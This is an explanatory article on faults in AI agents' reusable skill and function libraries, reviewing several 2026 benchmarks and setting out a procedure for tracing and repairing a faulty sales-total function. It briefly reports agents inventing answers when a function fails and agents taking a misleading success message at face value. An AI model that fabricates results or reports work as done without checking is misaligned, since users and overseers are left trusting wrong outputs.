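GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks with nested functions than with no library at all, while Claude's success rate did not fall. Nested functions often ran without an error in 95% to 99% of calls, so a low crash rate did not guarantee that a task was solved. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were silent wrong results.

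They blame the lower success mainly on errors that pass from one level to the next. In their example, the agent had to compile an encyclopedia of dog breeds. The lowest function returned an empty value for a rare breed's temperament without raising an error. The function above it crashed when it tried to split that value into words, and the function that compiled the encyclopedia failed too. If the second function had copied the value instead, the encyclopedia would have had a gap and no error message.

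The more functions a stored function relies on, the more likely a fault becomes. If each function has an independent 5% chance of a fault that affects the task, a function that relies on three others works without a fault 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and one that relies on twelve others does so 51% of the time (0.95¹³). Chen and colleagues add that tracing an error through several levels often takes more work than redoing the task with the basic tools.

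Flat reuse did better. Given unchanged functions saved from easy tasks, Claude solved all 21 hard tasks instead of 20, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 instead of 16. But the hard tasks were larger versions of the easy ones and used the same web services, so the context hardly changed. In a separate test of 48 tasks, Claude solved 43 with functions from earlier runs instead of 47 without them, and GPT-5.2 solved 43 instead of 45. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

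*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how faults pass from task to task. Its skills are mainly written instructions, some with scripts attached. Eleven models worked through 20 series of eight or nine office tasks, such as a series of stock audits, and started each series with an empty skill library. After every task, the model received a record of its attempt and a description of what was missing or wrong. It could then add, change or delete skills.

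Zhao and colleagues report that once an incorrect skill entered the library, agents often repeated its mistake in later tasks. They base this on reading the records and give no rate. The library's effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 118 of the 166 tasks with its library and 104 without one. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 77 with a library and 87 without, although it used a stored skill in 85% of tasks. Of the other nine models, five improved, one stayed the same and three each solved one task fewer.

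Zhao and colleagues report that the models differed more in their ability to recognise and repair bad skills than in their ability to write skills. The models also received a correction after every task, which most agents would not get. A silent wrong result brings no correction, so a fault in a real library could last longer.

One of the scripts they print also has a familiar kind of fault. Python's openpyxl library writes formulas into Excel files without calculating their results, so the script is supposed to fill in the missing values. The script's documentation says it handles lookups, averages and sums, but the code handles only formulas that copy another cell, such as `=B12`. For a workbook with six of those and 30 lookups, it would fill in six values, print "Patched 6 cached values" and leave the lookups empty. The accompanying instructions tell the agent to check afterwards that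 every formula has a value, but an agent that skips this step could easily mistake the message for success.

Another benchmark, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents benefit from skills they write themselves, again mainly written instructions. Three agents wrote skills for a task and then used them to solve it. Compared with using no skills, the success rate fell by 8.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills that people had selected raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same agents.

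However, wrong content was only one cause of the loss. Agents also failed to find skills they had written, and writing skills took effort away from the task. Agents used each skill only in the task they wrote it for, so the study doesn't measure how far an error spreads. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since Jiang and colleagues cite a loss of only 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark with different models.

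The skills people had selected also lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. The common cause was a skill that prescribed a single procedure without explaining when it applied. A stored function has the same weakness if there is no record of the context in which it is valid.

### When a crash does more harm

Silent failure does harm in three ways. First, it delays discovery of the error, which in the example above means 20 wrong results instead of one failure. Second, it hides the cause. A crash's error message gives the line and usually the value that caused the failure, while someone who finds a wrong total in autumn has to work out which file, function version and call produced it. Third, people trust the wrong number, so they act on it and may reject correct results that contradict it, as happened with Chang's structures.

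Crashes also do harm. In the encyclopedia example, one empty field for a rare breed stopped the whole job, even though the other breeds' entries may have been fine. If a customer had needed most of those entries that evening, a gap would have done less harm than the crash.

Agents can often work around a crash, but some do so better than others. In one of SkillCraft's tests, agents wrote scripts for immediate use without saving them, and only 68% of the script runs succeeded. Even so, Claude solved 46 of 48 tasks this way, compared with 47 when it used only the basic tools. GPT-5.2 solved 41 with scripts and 45 with only the basic tools. The failed runs therefore made almost no difference to Claude's results, but they may explain why GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks with scripts.

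A workaround can be dangerous because it can turn a visible failure into a silent one. The agent may skip dates its function can't read, or invent an answer, as some agents did in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues.

Checks that turn wrong results into errors also stop some correct calls. Suppose 1% of a function's calls return a wrong result, and a new check catches all of them but also stops 2% of the correct calls. In 1,000 calls, the check prevents ten wrong results and stops the function about 30 times. It is worth having if a wrong result does more than three times as much harm as a stop. That is likely for a function that pays invoices, but less likely for one that suggests photo titles, because a person will see a bad title and can quickly change it. People also learn to ignore a check that often raises false alarms, which makes them less likely to notice the real errors.

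Which failure is worse depends mostly on what happens to the value next.

| Situation | Usually worse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice or sends a report without review | Silent wrong result | Nobody sees the value before it does harm |
| Other functions or saved files use the value | Silent wrong result | One fault leads to many wrong results, and the cause becomes hard to find |
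| Several agents use the function to check each other | Silent wrong result | They all agree on the wrong answer |
| A person compares every total with the shop's own report on the same day | Crash, if the work is urgent | The person will find a wrong total almost as quickly as a crash |
| One optional item is missing from a long job | Crash | It stops work that is useful without the item |
| A greenhouse heater gets no new temperature reading at night | Crash | Heating by a recent reading is safer than no heating, provided that an alarm reports the fault |

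## Correcting the library and the results after a fault is found

Repairing a faulty function prevents new errors, but the old ones remain in reports, tables and other functions' results. The following procedure first stops further damage, then corrects the results and the code. None of the studies described below tested the whole procedure.

1. Block the function.
2. Reproduce the fault on the smallest input that shows it.
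3. Find the contexts in which the function is wrong.
4. List every call, every dependent function and every saved output.
5. Recompute the affected results, or mark them as doubtful.
6. Repair the function or narrow its stated scope.
7. Add the failing case to its tests.
8. Release a new version without overwriting the old one.

### Blocking the function and locating the fault

Suppose the British shop notices that the agent's April total of 400 doesn't match the 300 in its own books. Nobody knows yet that the sales function always reads dates as month first, and agents may still call it. Replacing the function's code with an error stops all calls to it, including those from other stored functions. Hiding it from the library's search wouldn't stop those functions, because they call it by name.

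```python
def total_sales_for_month(*args, **kwargs):
    raise RuntimeError(
        "Do not use version 1: it returned a wrong April total. "
        "Write new code for this task."
    )
```

The callers need a quick check for code that would swallow this error.

To reproduce the fault, a person or an agent runs the old version outside the library, on the original file and the same machine. If the result is now correct, the cause probably lies outside the code, for example in leftover state. If the result is wrong again, they can remove rows until only those needed to produce the error are left. Here one row is enough, because the function returns an April total of 0 for a single sale of 100 on 03/04/2026.

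Changing the date in that row shows when the fault occurs. A sale dated 04/04 gives the right total in either date order, and one dated 18/04 causes an error. The function therefore misreads a date silently only if the day comes first, is 12 or less, and differs from the month.

### A search through 40 calls

The log contains 40 calls to this version. Two other stored functions depend on it: `commission`, which returns 5% of the monthly total, and `bonus_due`, which checks whether the total has reached 350. The agent also saved some totals in a table of past sales.

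Most of the files don't need a close look. If a file contains a date such as 04/18, the month must come first, so the function read the file correctly.

| What the log and the files show | Calls | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The function stopped because a date began with a number above 12 | 4 | Check what the agent did instead |
| The second number in some date is above 12 | 27 | Nothing |
| Every date could be read either way | 9 | Find out which order the shop uses |

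Two of the nine unclear files came from American shops and seven from British ones. The next table shows the calls for those seven.

| Call | Caller | Returned | Correct total | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agent | 400 | 300 | Wrong row in the table of past sales |
| 17 | Agent | 250 | 310 | Wrong report to a shop |
| 23 | `commission` | 600 | 500 | Commission of 30 instead of 25 |
| 29 | `bonus_due` | 900 | 780 | None, because the bonus was due anyway |
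| 34 | `bonus_due` | 380 | 340 | A bonus that the shop did not owe |
| 36 | Agent | 120 | 120 | None |
| 38 | Agent | 210 | Unknown | Doubtful row in the table of past sales |

Five totals were wrong. Call 36 was correct by luck, and nobody can check call 38 because a newer export overwrote its input file. Call 29 shows why recomputing the results of dependent functions is better than assuming they are all wrong.

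In the table of past sales, 300 replaces 400, and the 210 is visibly marked as unconfirmed. The search then moves on to everything that has since read the table, such as a task that used it to order stock for the following April. The search ends when no remaining result depends on a changed or doubtful value.

Marking can start at once, but recomputing needs code that is known to work. That code can be a short script whose totals match the shops' own reports, or the repaired function once it has passed its tests.

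The call log doesn't show which functions copied the faulty line. A text search of the library for `%m/%d/%Y` finds exact copies but misses code that makes the same assumption without using that string. Someone also has to look for tests whose expected values came from the faulty function.

### Records that make the search possible

The search above relied on an entry like this for every call:

```json
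{
  "call": 11,
  "time": "2026-05-06T09:14:00Z",
  "function": "total_sales_for_month",
  "version": 1,
  "caller": "agent",
  "task": "april-report",
  "arguments": {"path": "sales.csv", "year": 2026, "month": 4},
  "input_copy": "inputs/000011.csv",
  "input_fingerprint": "9f2c41d7",
  "system": "Python 3.13, Ubuntu",
  "status": "complete",
  "result": 400,
  "written_to": ["past_sales.csv, row 9"]
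}
```

The fingerprint, also called a hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes, its fingerprint almost certainly changes too. Comparing fingerprints can prove that today's `sales.csv` is not the file the function read, but the old file can't be restored from its fingerprint. For call 38, the system had kept a fingerprint but no copy.

| Record | What it makes possible | What happens without it |
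|---|---|---|
| Function version | Separating calls made before and after a change | Every call is suspect |
| Arguments and a copy of the input | Recomputing the result | The result can only be marked as doubtful |
| Caller and task | Finding results of dependent functions | Someone has to read the code of every function that might call this one |
| Where the result went | Finding saved rows and reports | Someone has to search every file, and may miss rounded or combined values |
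| Code of the old version | Reproducing the fault | Nobody can tell whether this fault caused a given error |

Data from a live website or database is the hardest to recover because the same request may return something different later, so the log has to keep the response as well as the request. Even a complete log doesn't cover what people do with the results. It can show that the agent sent a report to a shop, but not whom the shop forwarded it to or what anyone decided because of it.

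Copies of inputs take up space and may contain customer data, so a company may have to delete them after a while. It can first record the properties that a later search is likely to need, such as the date format and the number of rows.

### Releasing a repair without breaking its callers

Version 2 of the sales function has a required `date_format` argument. If callers can't supply the format, the alternative is to limit the function to files that put the month first. The code should enforce this limit by stopping unless at least one date in the file has a second number above 12.

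The one-row file becomes a permanent test. When its date is read with the day first, the April total should be 100. The old version returns 0, which confirms that the test exposes the fault. The new version then goes through the same admission check as a new function.

As a further test, someone can run version 2 with the right date format on the 39 of the 40 logged calls whose inputs survive.

| Calls | Expected result of version 2 |
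|---|---|
| 30 | Same total as before |
| 5 | The corrected total |
| 4 | A total instead of an error |

Any other difference means that the repair changed something it shouldn't have.

Even a correct repair can cause wrong results in callers that had compensated for the fault. Suppose the agent that wrote `commission` had noticed that British dates came out wrong, so it swapped the day and month in the file before calling version 1 and got the correct total of 300. If version 2 recognised British shops and read their files with the day first, it would misread the swapped dates and return 400, making the commission wrong without raising an error.

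A required argument prevents this at first, because the old call leaves it out and Python raises an exception. Whoever updates the call must then remove the swap too. Until then, `commission` can keep using version 1 if the library stores both versions and someone has confirmed that the swap works.

No experiment here tested code that had compensated for a fault. The closest evidence comes from agents whose models were trained while their skills changed. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote such agents' skills, which were written instructions. One rewording that kept the meaning lowered the success rate by 10.9 points, from 50.3%, in a simulation of school science experiments. Across six combinations of training method and benchmark, the most harmful rewrite lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, though some of those rewrites contained deliberately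 wrong advice.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to how training selects skills. Training keeps a change to a skill if it helps the current model, so the model and skills become fitted to each other, and later changes to the skills tend to make performance worse. A function that passed its tests while calling version 1 of another function was selected in a similar way, so it should be retested with version 2 and switched only if it passes.

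### Defects that build up across a library

The procedure so far starts with a known fault, but *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that looks for defects before anyone reports one. For each skill, the program stores the conditions for calling it, the operation, the output type, a check on the output, and known ways it can fail. It also links skills in a graph. Some links show that one skill uses another's output, which helps find dependent functions. Others show whether the types match, whether two skills are duplicates, and whether they reach the same goal by different means.

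The program then gives each skill five scores. The last column applies them to the sales function with the date fault.

| Score | What it measures | What it would show for the sales function |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Share of recent uses that succeeded | Little, if tasks with a wrong total count as solved |
| Redundancy | Number of duplicates | Nothing |
| Compatibility | Share of dependent skills that can accept the output type | Nothing, because 300 and 400 are both numbers |
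| Failure risk | Share of uses that failed | The four crashes |
| Validation gap | Whether the skill lacks an output check | A warning, if there is no check |

Utility and failure risk depend on task success, so they can miss a silent fault. The search for missing checks, which does not depend on task success, is the most useful of the five here.

Depending on the scores, the program merges duplicates, removes little-used copies, repairs risky skills, or adds output checks and type converters. It can also pass risk from a skill to those that depend on it:

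new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it uses

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a function's risk is passed on to the functions that use it. With α = 0.5, a commission function with a risk of 0.1 that uses a sales function with a risk of 0.9 gets a risk of 0.5 after one update. Passing on risk is a sensible way to decide where to add checks, but a silent fault in the sales function leaves that function's own risk low, so there is little to pass on. In the experiments, turning this step off lowered the success rate only from 79.5% to 79.0%.

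Song and colleagues call their skills executable, but they tested the program on a library built from 229 instruction documents. They used ALFWorld, a benchmark that simulates household tasks in text, and graded planned actions against a reference plan without carrying them out. The repairs they tested were simple, such as restoring a missing file from a duplicate, and would not correct a wrong date format.

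The researchers' complete system solved 79.5% of the tasks, and the best competing system solved 70.6%. When they used only the maintenance program with seven other agents, success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. That test used a library of 200 skills with no planted defects, so it doesn't show how well the program repairs faults. Maintaining 2,000 skills cost only about a quarter of a cent.

### Rewrites that make a skill worse

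A new version can be worse than the one it replaces. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model rewrites a skill after every task. The skills were written instructions, and the researchers scored each version by its success on a separate set of tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites, 42.2% scored lower than the version they came from and 50.0% scored higher. The share that scored lower was only slightly smaller, 40.0% of 900 rewrites, for a model trained to write better skills. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the researchers tested each version only once on each task.

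On ALFWorld, two small models had an average success rate of 36.7% without skills, 45.5% when every skill rewrite was adopted, and 56.5% when a selector could reject rewrites. On a set of simulated science experiments, adopting every rewrite gave 9.4%, slightly below the 10.2% without skills, and using the selector gave 15.3%.

The selector is a small model that reads the old and new texts and picks the one it expects to work better. It accepted about 43% of the rewrites. It was trained on task success, so it could learn to prefer a skill that produces believable wrong answers. Wang and colleagues built it because testing every rewrite on whole tasks would cost too much. That reason is weaker for a stored function, since a program can run the new version on all the function's tests and logged inputs without a model. Wang and colleagues also recommend recording versions, but leave returning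 to an earlier one to future work.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each revision against past experience. Each skill is a written strategy with a contract, which is a list of criteria that a program can check against the agent's actions and observations. After a task, the program compares the result of this check with the task's outcome.

| Contract | Task | Interpretation |
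|---|---|---|
| Passed | Solved | The contract agrees with the evidence |
| Failed | Not solved | The contract agrees with the evidence |
| Passed | Not solved | The contract may be too lenient |
| Failed | Solved | The contract may be too strict |

For example, one contract passed a run in which the agent had collected only one of two required objects, so a revision made it count distinct objects. Another contract treated two identical actions in a row as a pointless loop, but a successful run contained such a pair, so a revision raised the limit to three.

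Before accepting a revision, the program applies the old and new contracts to stored runs. Compared with the old contract, the new one must not disagree with the outcomes more often, fail a larger share of the solved runs, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on solved and unsolved runs). The revised loop rule met these conditions although it still failed two thirds of the solved runs. Passing the test therefore shows only that a revision is no worse than the old contract on past evidence.

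Without this test, the system adopted 46 revisions, nine of which were worse on at least one measure, and the agent solved 75.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. With it, the system adopted ten revisions and the agent solved 95.3%. Training may explain part of that gap, because the agent's model was trained while the library changed. With the trained model held fixed, the agent solved 78.6% of the tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the revised one.

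The method could make a silent fault worse. Suppose a contract correctly requires the agent to read British dates with the day first. The agent reads them the wrong way round and reports a total of 400, which looks plausible, so the task is marked as solved even though the output fails the contract. The system may then treat the contract as too strict and loosen the one criterion that caught the error. The test on past runs wouldn't reliably prevent this, because it relies on outcomes judged the same way. The method needs an outcome that someone has checked independently, such as the shop's own total.

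Ma and colleagues store a version number with each contract, along with the reason for each change and the runs that prompted it. That is a good model for a function's history. But an accepted revision replaces the old contract, whereas a function library must also keep the old code to reproduce past results.

### When to delete a function

A skill can also become harmful after a long period of good results. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked written skills while a model trained on household tasks, online shopping and questions that required a search. A skill's fitness was the share of tasks the agent solved when it had received that skill. New skills began on trial and became "stable" at a fitness of at least 0.7 after 30 uses. The system retired a skill if its fitness fell below 0.4 after enough use.

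Of 318 retired skills, 57.2% had once been stable. Ge and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to rigid procedures that hindered the model as it improved. Stored code can similarly become outdated when a newer model would write a better function, or when the files it was written for change.

Retirement itself helped only a little. Without it, the success rate fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on the household tasks and from 78.4% to 75.9% on the shopping tasks. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

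Fitness is a poor guide to silent faults because it, too, depends on task success and because it averages over contexts. Even if somebody had counted all five wrong totals and all four crashes of the sales function as failures, 31 of its 40 calls would still be successes. Its fitness would be 0.78, high enough for the function to count as stable, although it fails for most British files.

A function that is wrong in one well-defined context is usually worth repairing, especially if other functions depend on it. Deletion is the better choice in these cases:

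- Another tested function already does the same job.
- Nobody can say in which contexts the function is right.
- The file format or website it was written for no longer exists.
- Few callers need it, and an agent can easily write the code again.
- Earlier repairs have repeatedly introduced new faults.

Skill-V has no way to delete a skill. Ma and colleagues note that the system can only place tighter and tighter restrictions on a fundamentally bad strategy. A stored function treated this way would eventually reject almost every input but still take up space in the list the agent searches.

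Deleting a function should stop the agent from choosing it, but its code, tests and call log should stay in the records because they are needed if someone later discovers another wrong result. A short note on why the function was removed, such as "assumed that the month comes first", can go into the instructions for writing new functions, so that the agent doesn't store the same mistake again under another name.
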